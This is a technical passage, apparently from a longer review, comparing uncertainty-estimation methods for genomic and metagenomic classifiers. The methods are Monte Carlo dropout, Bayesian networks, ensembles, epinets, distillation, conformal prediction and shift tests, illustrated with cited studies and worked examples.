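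Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random share of a layer's nodes at each step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but with Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run each read through the network many times, using a different random set of nodes each time.

A Bayesian neural network learns a range of plausible values for each weight, usually a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation, so it has twice as many numbers to learn as a standard network. To make a prediction, the software draws every weight from its curve, runs the network, and repeats this many times. Calculating the exact curves is infeasible. A common approximation, variational inference, adds a penalty to the training loss for curves that differ from a starting assumption called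 the prior. A weight that the data barely constrain therefore keeps a wide curve.

### Splitting the entropy

In bits, the entropy of a prediction is 0 if the prediction is certain and 1 if it is evenly split between two classes. If $p_t$ is the prediction of member *t* (or of one dropout run, or one draw of the weights) and $\bar p$ is the average of all *T* predictions, then

$$H[\bar p] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t] + I, \qquad H[p] = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

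The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty within each prediction and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remaining term, *I*, is the mutual information, which measures disagreement between the predictions and estimates epistemic uncertainty.

| Member A's probabilities | Member B's probabilities | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
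|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 98/2 | 98/2 | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 50/50 in the first three rows, so the average alone can't distinguish an ambiguous read from one on which the members disagree. In the last row both members are confident and agree, so neither part of the entropy would reveal the error if the read came from a genus outside the training data.

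### Confident agreement on unfamiliar reads

That last case is common because ensemble members share a design, a loss function and a training set, so they tend to learn the same shortcuts. If they all rely on GC content, for example, they will all make the same mistake about a new bacterium. They would disagree only if some members had learned a different feature that pointed to another class.

Softmax can also hide differences between ensemble members. Suppose an ensemble has three one-feature networks with logits of 2.5*h*, 3*h* (the earlier network) and 3.5*h*. At *h* = 1, among the training examples, their confidences are 0.92, 0.95 and 0.97. At *h* = 10, far from any example, the logits are 25, 30 and 35, which are ten times as far apart, but all three confidences are practically 1, so the measured disagreement is almost zero. This fits Liu and colleagues' crescent example, in which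 a ten-network ensemble was confident about a distant cloud of points.

On the bacteria benchmark, Ren and colleagues still found that ensembles improved on a single classifier.

| Number of classifiers | AUROC for new genera | FPR80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.669 |
| 5 | 0.682 | 0.589 |
| 10 | 0.690 | 0.574 |
| 20 | 0.695 | 0.570 |

Most of the gain came from the first five networks. Going from five to 20 quadrupled the computing and added only 0.013 to the AUROC. Averaging reduces the random part of the members' errors but not the errors they share, and if this trend continued, even a very large ensemble would probably stay near 0.70. The likelihood ratio reached 0.755 with two networks. Ensembles helped more with images in the same study, where five networks raised the AUROC from 0.734 to 0.839 for distinguishing handwritten digits from clothing.

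### Noisy labels and rare classes

The most detailed genomic comparison of the three methods is *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, by Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler, which uses three tasks. In the first, networks identified which of six proteins binds a simulated 150-letter DNA sequence, based on a short pattern planted in the sequence. The second used real human RNA and three proteins that bind it. In the third, networks assigned bone marrow cells to four types, using gene expression data that a separate network had compressed to 20 numbers per cell.

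The ensemble had ten members, and the other two methods used 100 runs per input. Saran and colleagues trained all three to similar accuracy so that differences in uncertainty would not simply reflect differences in accuracy. They repeated everything with five random splits of the data. They then altered the training data in one way at a time and checked where the standard deviation of the predictions rose.

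One test imitated wrong labels by swapping the labels of half the sequences belonging to two of the six proteins in the simulated DNA. With dropout, the median standard deviation rose about 74-fold for the two mislabelled proteins and 3-fold for the other four. The rises were about 90-fold and 9-fold for the Bayesian network, and 28-fold and 12-fold for the ensemble. All three methods therefore distinguished the mislabelled proteins from the others, but the ensemble did so less clearly.

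The ensemble's standard deviation rose well before its accuracy fell. When 15% of the two proteins' labels were swapped, the ensemble was still 95% accurate on clean test data, but its standard deviation for those proteins had risen about 20-fold. A laboratory could look for bad labels this way if it had a clean set of similar data for comparison.

This experiment also shows a weakness of the entropy split. Swapped labels are noise in the data, so in theory they should raise the expected entropy but not the mutual information. The mutual information also rose, and Saran and colleagues think this happened because the networks had partly memorised the wrong labels. High mutual information therefore doesn't prove that an input is unfamiliar.

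A test of class imbalance cut the number of erythroblasts, the precursors of red blood cells, in the training data from 2,673 to 587. Among cells that the classifier labelled as erythroblasts, the standard deviation then rose about 49-fold with the Bayesian network, 2.3-fold with the ensemble and not at all with dropout.

On the RNA data, Saran and colleagues created imbalance the opposite way, by adding sequences for the two more common proteins and leaving the rarest, QKI, almost unchanged. The Bayesian network and dropout became less certain when they predicted QKI, while the ensemble became more certain about all three proteins. Saran and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the ensemble. That seems a little harsh, because the larger training set had nearly five times as many sequences, which justified some extra confidence. The ensemble's accuracy on the same test sequences rose slightly,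 from 96% to 97%, and its calibration error barely changed (0.016 to 0.018). But these figures cover all three proteins together, so the ensemble could still be overconfident about QKI.

### Human-trained networks on coronavirus genomes

The test closest to OOD detection applied the networks trained on human RNA to eight coronavirus genomes, cut into 150-letter windows. The standard deviation separated viral windows from human test sequences with an AUROC of 0.87 for the Bayesian network, 0.84 for the ensemble and 0.89 for dropout.

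A laboratory without viral examples would have to set its threshold using human data alone. Saran and colleagues put it at the 95th percentile of the human scores, which wrongly flags 5% of human sequences. At this threshold, dropout did best, flagging 41% of viral windows, followed by the Bayesian network at 35% and the ensemble at 26%. The AUROCs look much better because most human sequences score close to zero, so a viral window can outrank them without reaching the threshold set by the most uncertain ones.

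These results probably overstate how well the methods would work for a classifier that identifies organisms. Every human sequence in the experiment came from a site where one of the three proteins binds, but many viral windows probably contain no such site. In the simulated DNA, removing the planted patterns raised the standard deviation more than 100-fold with every method. The networks may therefore have been reacting to missing binding sites as much as to viral RNA. The viral genomes are also richer in A and T (U in RNA) than human transcripts. Testing the networks on human RNA that has no binding sites and matches the viruses in composition would separate these explanations.

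Nobody has measured where the proteins bind these viral windows, so the experiment also can't show whether the flagged predictions were wrong.

### Why dropout was uncertain about every cell

Dropout had the highest AUROC on viral RNA. On the bone marrow cells, its predictions were about 99% accurate when averaged, yet their median standard deviation was 0.14–0.22, depending on the data split. Rejecting every prediction with a standard deviation above 0.1 would have discarded most of the correct answers.

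The network's small size is a likely cause. The cell classifier had only ten nodes per layer and a dropout rate of 0.3. If ten nodes contribute equally to a logit, dropout at this rate makes their total vary by about 21% from run to run. The sequence networks had a layer of 250 nodes with a dropout rate of 0.25, for which the same calculation gives about 4%. Dropout therefore makes the small network's output vary more, even for cells like those it was trained on.

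The dropout rate affects the median standard deviation. Halving the rate to 0.15 on the trained cell classifier reduced the median from 0.18 to 0.08. On simulated DNA, raising the rate from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the median from 0.0035 to 0.16, but also made the network uncertain about every sequence. Saran and colleagues didn't vary the width of the layers, so that part of the explanation remains untested.

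The dropout scores still gave some information about errors. Among the tenth of cells with the highest scores, 6% had the wrong label, compared with 1% of all cells. The Bayesian network did better, with 11% compared with 1.2%. The ensemble did worst, with wrong labels for only 0.6% of its most uncertain cells, compared with 1.1% of all cells. Activated T cells made up 93% of its most uncertain cells, so its score mostly picked out a cell type rather than mistakes.

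The ensemble was also far too underconfident on this task. Its accuracy was 99% but its average confidence was 75%, because its members gave different probabilities for cells that they all classified correctly. Ensembles of SNGPs were also underconfident on bacteria, but less so.

Saran and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers worked on new patients. When they left all the cells of one sample out of classifier training, accuracy on that sample was still 98–100%, and the uncertainty scores stayed at their usual level. This is encouraging, but the network that compresses the data is designed to remove differences between donors and laboratories. The uncertainty scores can only reflect differences that remain after compression, so if compression makes an abnormal cell look normal, none of the three methods can flag it.

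### A different winner for each measure

The table shows some of Saran and colleagues' results. The label-noise rows give the rise in standard deviation for the swapped proteins divided by the rise for the others, calculated from the published shifts.

| Measure | Bayesian network | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, viral against human RNA | 0.87 | 0.84 | **0.89** |
| Median standard deviation on viral RNA | **0.17** | 0.15 | 0.12 |
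| Label noise, all test sequences | 10 | 2.3 | **23** |
| Label noise, only sequences assigned to the protein in question | 10 | **70** | 25 |
| Rise for erythroblasts after their numbers were cut | **49-fold** | 2.3-fold | None |
| Calibration error (ECE) on cells, lower is better | **0.004** | 0.237 | 0.090 |

Some of these measures depend on the size of the scores, while others, such as AUROC, depend only on their order. The Bayesian network had the highest typical score on viral RNA, but doubling all of a method's scores would raise its typical score without improving detection. The ratio of viral to human scores depends on how low the human scores are. Dropout's median score rose about 12,000-fold, from about 0.00001 on human RNA to 0.12 on viral RNA, while the Bayesian network's rose about 425-fold, from 0.0004 to 0.17.

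The ranking also depends on the choice of inputs. For label noise, the ensemble goes from last to first when the measure covers only sequences that the network assigns to the protein in question, so Saran and colleagues don't rank the methods on it.

They prefer the Bayesian network overall because its response to imbalance was the most consistent. A laboratory that wants to detect unfamiliar sequences has less reason to choose it, because dropout was much easier to train and the two methods' AUROCs overlapped across the five data splits (0.85–0.90 for the Bayesian network and 0.87–0.91 for dropout).

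The Bayesian network also served as a filter on a harder task with 27 RNA-binding proteins. The filter kept the 65% of predictions with a standard deviation below 0.1, which raised average precision, a measure similar to AUPRC, from 0.20 to 0.22. Keeping only the most certain tenth raised it to 0.36. The filter kept 57% of sequences for the five proteins with the least training data, compared with 68% for the five with the most. In a pathogen test, a similar filter could discard more of the evidence for rare organisms.

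### Uncertainty heads for genomic language models

Training ten copies of a large genomic language model is too expensive for most laboratories. In *Uncertainty-Aware Fine-Tuning in Genomic Language Models*, Hearne and Rosen (2025) instead left a 100-million-parameter version of Nucleotide Transformer unchanged and trained only a small classifier, or head, on its features. They compared heads that used Monte Carlo dropout with heads that used an epinet.

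An epinet is a small extra network that takes the classifier's features and a random input, and adjusts the classifier's output. Different random inputs give different predictions for the same read, and training should make these predictions agree where data are plentiful. The large model runs once per read, and only the epinet has to be rerun for each random input.

Both heads learned to classify bacterial reads, and Hearne and Rosen then used mutual information to detect reads from organisms outside the training data.

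| Unfamiliar reads | AUROC with dropout | AUROC with epinet |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria left out of training | 0.527 | 0.643 |
| Archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria | 0.436 | 0.744 |
| Viruses | 0.447 | 0.775 |

The epinet was better than dropout throughout. Dropout predictions tended to vary less for archaea and viruses than for known bacteria, and ensembles can show the same confident agreement. The epinet was still weak on new bacteria, probably the most important group for a laboratory that identifies bacterial pathogens.

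Dropout was better calibrated than the epinet on a gene classification task without distribution shift. The study measured calibration error as a mean squared error, which was 0.008 for dropout and 0.028 for the epinet. The square roots of these values correspond to typical gaps of about 9 and 17 percentage points between predicted probability and observed frequency.

Dropout's failure on viruses here contrasts with its AUROC of 0.89 on coronaviruses. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the position of the dropout layers may partly explain the gap. Saran and colleagues used dropout throughout the network, so both the features and the final answer varied between runs. When dropout is confined to a head on a frozen model, every run starts from identical features. If those features make a virus look like a known bacterium, the error affects every run. Saran and colleagues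 also tried dropout in the last layer alone, and the scores on sequences shrank almost to zero, although they still rose for mislabelled proteins.

Hearne and Rosen published their results as a one-page conference abstract, so the results need confirmation. A preprint by Hearne, Refahi and colleagues (2026), *Improving genomic language model reliability under distribution shift*, covers more models and tasks. It reports that epinets can improve reliability across several genomic language models. Temperature scaling can too, and it is far simpler, but it produces no disagreement between predictions to measure.

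### One network that imitates ten

DEGU, short for Distilling Ensembles for Genomic Uncertainty-aware models, keeps the ensemble during training and replaces it with one network afterwards. Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, trained it to predict measurements such as how strongly a stretch of DNA activates a gene. The method has three steps:

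1. Train ten "teacher" networks from different random starting weights.
2. Run every training sequence through all ten, and record the mean and standard deviation of their predictions.
3. Train one "student" network of the same design to predict both numbers from the sequence.

If the teachers predict an average activity of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the student learns to output 2.0 and 0.3. With at least three repeats of the laboratory experiment, the student can also learn to predict how much the repeats vary, which estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. Because the models predict measurements rather than class probabilities, softmax can't obscure differences between the teachers.

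The student networks predicted better than ordinarily trained networks and nearly as well as the full ensemble. Students trained on a quarter of the fruit-fly data did about as well as ordinary networks trained on all of it. The students' uncertainty estimates correlated strongly with the disagreement among the teacher networks.

DEGU partly solves the problem of labelling altered DNA, because the teachers can label each altered sequence with a prediction and a measure of how much their predictions differ. Zhou and colleagues trained some students on mutated, rearranged or shuffled sequences labelled this way. These students matched the ensemble more closely on altered test sequences and made slightly better predictions for unaltered ones.

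Agreement with the ensemble is a limited test of the student's accuracy, however. Zhou and colleagues had no laboratory measurements for the altered sequences, so they used the average of ten teachers in place of the truth. If all ten make the same mistake, a student that copies it still scores well. The student's uncertainty estimate is also a prediction of how much the teachers disagree, and for a sequence unlike any in its training data, it may be low even where the teachers would differ widely.

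Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, warn that existing distillation methods struggle to preserve an ensemble's uncertainty, partly because smaller networks vary less. This is less of a concern for DEGU, whose students are as large as their teachers, but a laboratory that wanted a smaller student would have to check whether it preserved the ensemble's uncertainty.

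### Computing cost

| Method | Training | Work for each new input |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | Ten networks | Ten runs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network | 100 runs in Saran and colleagues' tests |
| Bayesian network | One network with twice the parameters and slower training | 100 runs in Saran and colleagues' tests |
| Epinet on a frozen language model | A small head | One run of the large model and several of the head |
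| DEGU | Ten teachers and a student | One run |

Dropout takes little computation to train but can take a lot to use. Running a model 100 times on each of 10 million reads requires a billion runs, compared with 100 million for an ensemble of ten and 10 million for a DEGU student. Saran and colleagues tested whether fewer runs would be enough by comparing the order they gave the RNA sequences with the order from the full set. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, five of the ten ensemble members scored 0.90, while five dropout runs scored 0.78 and 50 scored 0.91. The ensemble's score is somewhat inflated because the five members make up half of the set they are compared with.

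Bayesian networks were the hardest to train. Saran and colleagues allowed them up to 1,000 passes through the training data, compared with 50 for most of the ordinary networks, so training one Bayesian network could take longer than training an ensemble of ten networks. Training was also sensitive to the learning rate and sometimes failed. In a version of the RNA task where several proteins could bind the same sequence, one of the five runs reached an accuracy of only 0.65, while the other four reached 0.92–0.95.

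*Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* presents software that classifies written pathology reports for cancer registries. The paper describes ensembles as requiring too much computation for use in registries across the country, so it uses an ensemble to train a single network instead, to try to reduce confident mistakes. A DNA laboratory would face the same trade-off with many more inputs, since one spinal-fluid sample can contain more reads than a registry has reports.

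## Turning an uncertainty score into a decision

An ensemble, a feature distance or a likelihood ratio gives each input a score. The laboratory still has to decide when to accept the classifier's output and when to refer the input to a person or another test.

### The cost of an error and the cost of a review

Suppose the classifier's best answer is correct with probability *p*, a wrong answer costs $C_{\text{error}}$ and a review costs $C_{\text{review}}$. Answering costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}}$ on average, so the classifier should answer only if

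$$(1 - p)\,C_{\text{error}} < C_{\text{review}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

If a wrong answer has a loss of 50 and a review has a loss of 1, the classifier should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 98%. At 95%, answering has an expected loss of 2.5, more than the loss from a review.

The rule assumes that a review always finds the right answer. If reviewers are wrong 1% of the time, the expected cost of a review is 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.5, and the threshold falls to 97%. Different mistakes can also have different costs. If calling a resistant infection susceptible costs 50 and the opposite mistake costs 2, the classifier may answer "resistant" when its confidence is above 50%, but "susceptible" only when it is above 98%.

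A laboratory with too few reviewers needs to rank records for review as well as set a threshold. In Nanayakkara and Pokhrel's hantavirus system, a record can move up the queue because it looks dangerous or because its classification is uncertain. The cost rule suggests ranking records by the expected saving from review, $(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}} - C_{\text{review}}$. If a review costs 1, a 5% chance of an error that costs 50 gives a saving of 1.5, and a 40% chance of an error that costs 4 gives 0.6, so the more confident prediction should be reviewed first.

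### Temperature scaling and its limits

The rule only works if *p* is a real probability, and softmax confidence is often too high. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every logit by one constant, the temperature *T*:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose the *T* that maximizes the average log probability of the true classes on held-out examples. For a read with logits (6, 1, 0), the top probability is 0.991 at *T* = 1 and 0.883 at *T* = 2, so only the first would pass the 98% threshold. Changing *T* doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

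The held-out examples all come from known classes, so the corrected probability is valid only for inputs from those classes. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and no choice of temperature restores it.

If a share *u* of the inputs with a given confidence comes from unknown classes, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − *u*)*p*, where *p* is the calibrated probability for known classes. For *p* = 0.99, this chance drops below 0.98 when *u* exceeds about 1%. If *u* is 20%, the chance is 79%, and the expected loss from answering is about 10 instead of the 0.5 calculated from *p* alone. *u* can't be estimated from data on known classes because it depends on what the laboratory receives. A detector can lower the share of unknowns among accepted inputs, but in the earlier 10,000-read calculation, more than half of the accepted reads still came from unknown classes.

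### Error at each acceptance rate

A laboratory can also use labelled data to measure how much abstention reduces error. It sorts the inputs from most to least certain, accepts the most certain 10%, 20% and so on, and records the error rate among the accepted inputs each time. If the uncertainty score is useful, the error rate falls as the laboratory accepts fewer inputs. If the error rate stays flat, the score doesn't separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

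In a January 2026 preprint, *Robust Machine Learning for Regulatory Sequence Modeling*, Yang drew such curves for networks that predict the activity of regulatory DNA. The main experiment used simulated sequences of 1,000 letters with planted patterns. For each sequence, the network predicted an average activity and a variance, which together give a range that should contain the measured activity 90% of the time.

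| Test data | Mean squared error, all sequences | Error for the most certain 10–30% | Measurements inside the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.10 | 0.06 | 85% |
| Same patterns, but with changed effects on activity | 0.21 | 0.18 | 66% |
| Much noisier measurements | 1.50 | Above 1.3 | 30% |

A mild change in GC content did little harm. Abstention cut the error by about 40% on familiar data, by about 14% when the patterns' effects changed, and by even less under heavy noise. Giving the network a list of known patterns raised the share of measurements inside the range from 85% to 90% on familiar data and from 67% to 72% when the effects changed, but it didn't help with noise.

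The noise result is less serious than it looks. Yang describes the noise as corrupting the measurements, not the way the DNA controls activity. The network may therefore have predicted the underlying activity as well as before, while the measurements used to judge it got worse. A network that receives only the sequence cannot detect that the assay has become noisier.

Yang also tested the approach on real measurements of regulatory DNA. The network's error over all sequences was 1.03, slightly worse than the 0.98 from predicting the average activity every time. Keeping only the 30–40% of sequences with the most certain predictions reduced the network's error to 0.90–0.92. Yang takes this as evidence that the network can identify sequences it predicts reliably, but doesn't report the error from predicting the average on those same sequences. That error might also be lower, because their activities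 might be closer to the average.

### Setting a threshold without the future unknowns

No laboratory has examples of the organisms it will first meet next year, but it can use known inputs to control false alarms. López-De-Castro, García-Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation*, do this for software that identifies cell types from gene expression. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each cell's expression profile and then reconstructs it, and use the reconstruction error as a measure of how unusual the cell is. They then compare a new cell's score *s* with the scores of *n* known cells that were not used for training:

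$$p\text{-value} = \frac{1 + \text{number of known cells with a score of at least } s}{n + 1}$$

If 19 of 999 known cells score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 20/1,000 = 0.02. Flagging every cell with a p-value of 0.05 or less wrongly flags at most 5% of known cells on average, provided that the new known cells come from the same process as the old ones. There is no similar guarantee for how many new cell types the detector will catch. López-De-Castro and colleagues tested this by removing one cell type at a time from the reference data, and report that the detector identified the missing types effectively.

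A 5% false-alarm rate may be acceptable for cells but not for reads, because a sample of 10 million familiar reads would produce 500,000 false flags.

Removing known classes to imitate future ones also works for organisms. Kakabra, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonova*, present a neural network that names bacteria from their ribosomal RNA genes, including the 16S gene. They removed 200 species and some larger groups from the reference data, retrained the network, and counted how often it still gave a species name to a sequence from a removed species. They set the threshold so that the network left half of the sequences from known species without a species name. It then wrongly gave a species name to 4.3% of the removed species' sequences when they covered a 250-letter stretch of the 16S gene, and to 1.7% when they covered the whole gene.

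When Kakabra and colleagues removed up to 2,000 species, these error rates rose to 8.7% and 3.1%. Leaving 65% of known sequences unnamed brought the rate below 5% for every stretch of DNA tested. A threshold chosen in the first experiment would therefore have been too lenient for the second, although the second also had a smaller reference set. IDTAXA, an older program, wrongly named fewer new species than Taxonova in all four tests based on the 16S gene.

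The same confidence score can mean very different things in different settings. Kakabra and colleagues took each known sequence's confidence at its least certain taxonomic level. The median was 0.26 for one short stretch of the 16S gene and 0.999 for a much longer stretch covering several genes. They recommend choosing a target abstention rate and finding the threshold that produces it on held-out known sequences, instead of copying a threshold from another setting.

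Taxonova can also give a partial answer. It computes a confidence for each level from domain to species and never assigns a lower level more confidence than the level above it. If only the species is uncertain, it reports the genus. When the true species was missing from the reference data, confidence in the species dropped sharply while confidence in the genus stayed high. A genus name might help a doctor choose a treatment, so a partial answer can be less harmful than a wrong species or no answer.

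### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of classes that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works with any classifier:

1. Train the classifier on part of the labelled data and keep the other *n* examples for calibration.
2. Give each calibration example the score $s_i = 1 - p_{\text{true}}$, where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the classifier gives to the true class.
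3. Choose an error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the *k*th score as the threshold $\hat q$, where

$$k = \lceil (n + 1)(1 - \alpha) \rceil$$

4. For a new input, include every class whose probability is at least $1 - \hat q$.

The brackets in the formula mean rounding up. With 19 calibration reads and α = 0.1, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.85, the set includes every genus with a probability of at least 0.15. A read with probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007 gets one genus, and a read with 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 gets two.

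The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new read is equally likely. So the new read's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, and has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad, but a bad classifier produces large sets.

Coverage is an average over all inputs, so the error rate among single-genus sets can be higher than the overall rate. Suppose 40% of reads get two-genus sets, all containing the true genus, and the rest get single-genus sets. Overall coverage can then be 90% even if one in six of the single-genus sets is wrong. A laboratory that reports only single-genus sets therefore can't assume that 90% of its reports are right.

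Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, used the method to classify patients into three subtypes of a lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells. They trained a classifier on gene expression from one group of patients, set the target coverage to 95%, and tested it on 789 patients from another group. The ordinary classifier assigned the wrong subtype to 129 patients, and the conformal version marked 112 of these as uncertain. Coverage was about 97%. However, the conformal version gave 307 patients more than one possible subtype, so doctors would have had to resolve about 39% of cases another way.

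### Coverage when new classes appear

A set drawn from the known classes can never contain an unknown one. If 70% of reads come from unknown genera and coverage is 90% for the rest, overall coverage is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.27$$

Lowering α hardly helps, because even a classifier that listed every known genus for every read would reach only 30% coverage. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove the general result that coverage can't exceed the share of inputs that belong to known classes.

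The size of the set isn't a reliable sign of the problem either. According to *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, large sets usually reflect ambiguity between classes rather than a lack of knowledge. The *Dietzia* reads that earlier networks classified with high confidence would probably get single-genus sets. In the lymphoma study, Papangelou and colleagues also ran their classifier on 278 patients whose tumours did not fit any of the three subtypes, and it gave 84 of them (30%) a single subtype. The team considers these answers potentially useful, but if a tumour truly belongs to none of the subtypes, every possible set is wrong.

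Xie and colleagues add a "joker" to the set, a label that stands for any class not yet seen. They decide when to include it with a statistical test that uses an idea related to the Good–Turing estimate of how often new species appear. The estimate divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 50 species appear exactly once among 1,000 samples, the chance that the next sample contains a new species is about 5%.

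This solution still requires exchangeability, so the calibration data must include new classes as often as the laboratory will meet them. A consecutive series of hospital samples might do so, but the bacteria benchmark's training data would not, because they contain 100,000 reads from each of ten chosen genera. No genus appears exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new genus is zero.

### Weights and separate thresholds

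Other versions of conformal prediction handle narrower shifts. Weighted conformal prediction addresses covariate shift by weighting each calibration example by how common such inputs are in the new data, divided by how common they were in the calibration data. If GC-rich reads rise from 20% to 60% of reads, each GC-rich calibration read gets a weight of 3 and each of the others gets 0.5.

The laboratory has to estimate these ratios, and errors in them weaken the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a second classifier to estimate which subpopulation an input comes from, so its guarantee depends on how well calibrated that classifier is. Reweighting also can't account for a genus that has no examples in the calibration data.

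Class-conditional conformal prediction calculates a separate threshold for each class, which protects coverage against changes in class frequencies. In the English *E. coli* collection, 8% of isolates resisted cefotaxime, so a method could cover 98% of susceptible isolates and no resistant ones and still reach 90% coverage overall. In the African collection, where 85% were resistant, the same method's coverage would drop to about 15%. With a separate 90% guarantee for each class, overall coverage would stay at 90% whatever the mix of classes, as long as the isolates within each class remained similar.

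*Confidence-based prediction of antibiotic resistance at the patient level* calibrates separately for each combination of pathogen, antibiotic and result. The formula for *k* requires at least nine calibration examples per combination for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage. With fewer, the method has to include that result in every prediction set for that pathogen and antibiotic.

Separate thresholds can be unstable for rare cell types, so the software from López-De-Castro and colleagues also offers a compromise that groups cell types with similar calibration scores and calculates one threshold per group. It runs the new-cell-type detector before the conformal classifier, which is sensible because the coverage guarantee applies only to known types.

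### Checking the input before classification

Some unsuitable inputs are easy to recognise without running the classifier. Taxonova is designed for ribosomal RNA genes, but a user could submit any DNA. Kakabra and colleagues state that its softmax output is unreliable for other sequences and that the network has no built-in way to detect them, so they added a separate check that runs before it.

The check uses profile models, which are statistical descriptions of a gene family built from many known examples. Each model records which letters are common at each position and where letters tend to be missing or extra. Some also record which distant positions pair up when the RNA folds. Two programs use these models to search each sequence for a match to ribosomal RNA. A sequence passes if either program finds a match that would be very unlikely by chance. Otherwise, the software returns "Unclassified"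 at every level without running the network.

Kakabra and colleagues tested the check on 1,000 artificial problem sequences of 250 letters, made up of protein-coding genes, random letters, repeats and shuffled 16S genes. Without the check, the network assigned 9.2% of them to a phylum with a confidence of at least 0.9. The check rejected all 1,000. It did not measurably reduce species-level accuracy on artificial communities of known bacteria, and it changed the results for real samples only slightly.

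The shuffled genes make this a better test than random letters alone. They have the same GC content as real 16S genes, so a detector based on composition would have missed them. Still, all the problem sequences are far-OOD. The 16S gene of an undiscovered bacterium is a real ribosomal RNA gene, so it should pass the check, and the laboratory has to rely on Taxonova's confidence thresholds to avoid a wrong species name. Mitochondrial and chloroplast ribosomal RNA genes would make a harder test because they resemble bacterial ones.

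The approach suits classifiers with a narrow, well-defined input. A general read classifier accepts DNA from anywhere in a bacterial genome, so it can't use a single gene family to define valid input. It could still screen out human DNA, as the Minnesota spinal-fluid test does.

### From single reads to whole samples

High certainty about individual reads doesn't guarantee a correct result for the whole sample. In *Specified Certainty Classification, with Application to Read Classification for Reference-Guided Metagenomic Assembly*, Karr, Hauzel and colleagues (2021) assign each read a set of possible genomes, adding the most probable ones until their total probability reaches a chosen level. They point out that this level applies to each read separately. If a classifier assigns 10,000 reads to genomes with exactly 99% certainty, about 100 of the assignments will be wrong, and those 100 could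 all point to a pathogen that isn't in the sample.

Combining scores from thousands of reads can also help, because it can reveal a shift in the sample even when the score is weak for a single read. Suppose the scores of known reads have a standard deviation of 1, and unknown reads score 1 higher on average with the same spread. If both follow normal distributions, the AUROC is 0.76, about what the likelihood ratio achieved on the bacteria benchmark. When the share of unknown reads rises by 10 percentage points, the sample's average score rises by 0.1. With 10,000 independent reads, the standard error of the average is 0.01, so the rise is ten times the standard error and easy to detect.

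Real samples are harder to judge because they also differ for harmless reasons. If the share of unknown reads normally varies between patients with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the same 10-point rise is only two standard deviations above normal. Laboratories should therefore judge a sample's average against the spread of averages from many earlier samples, not just against the sampling error.

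An average also hides rare organisms. Even if all 475 *Leptospira* reads in the boy's spinal fluid had counted as unknown, they would have raised the average across his 3,063,784 reads by about 0.00016, roughly a quarter of the standard error. Pooling works well for detecting a faulty reagent or a changed sequencing method, which affects many reads, but it can miss a medically important infection that accounts for only a few.

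### Testing for a shift between batches

A two-sample test compares all the features of two batches instead of just an average score. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures whether inputs are more similar within batches than between them:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{average } k(x, x') + \text{average } k(y, y') - 2 \times \text{average } k(x, y)$$

Here *x* and *x′* come from the old batch, *y* and *y′* come from the new one, and *k* measures similarity, as the kernel in SNGP does. If both batches come from the same process, the statistic should be close to zero. To judge whether it is larger than chance would explain, we pool the batches, split them at random many times, and recalculate the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with a statistic at least as large as the original.

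Another method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier does better than guessing on held-out inputs, the batches differ. Neither test requires the true classes of the new inputs, so a laboratory can run both as soon as the data arrive.

For the same reason, an alarm doesn't show that accuracy fell. Papangelou and colleagues' MMD test found a significant difference between their two groups of lymphoma patients (p = 0.017), but the ordinary classifier's error was 16.25% on held-out patients from the first group and 16.35% on the second.

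*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in supply-chain data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Three standard measures, including MMD and a classifier test, signalled a shift in all eight prediction tasks. Conformal coverage fell by less than one percentage point in some tasks and by more than 70 in others. The strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the size of the fall (correlations of at most 0.19).

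Large batches make such alarms more common, since with millions of reads even a trivial change in GC content becomes statistically significant. Frequent testing also adds alarms. A laboratory that tests every day at the 5% level should expect a false alarm about every 20 days even if nothing changes. A test that raises no alarm doesn't prove that the classifier is still accurate, because concept shift can ruin accuracy without changing the inputs.

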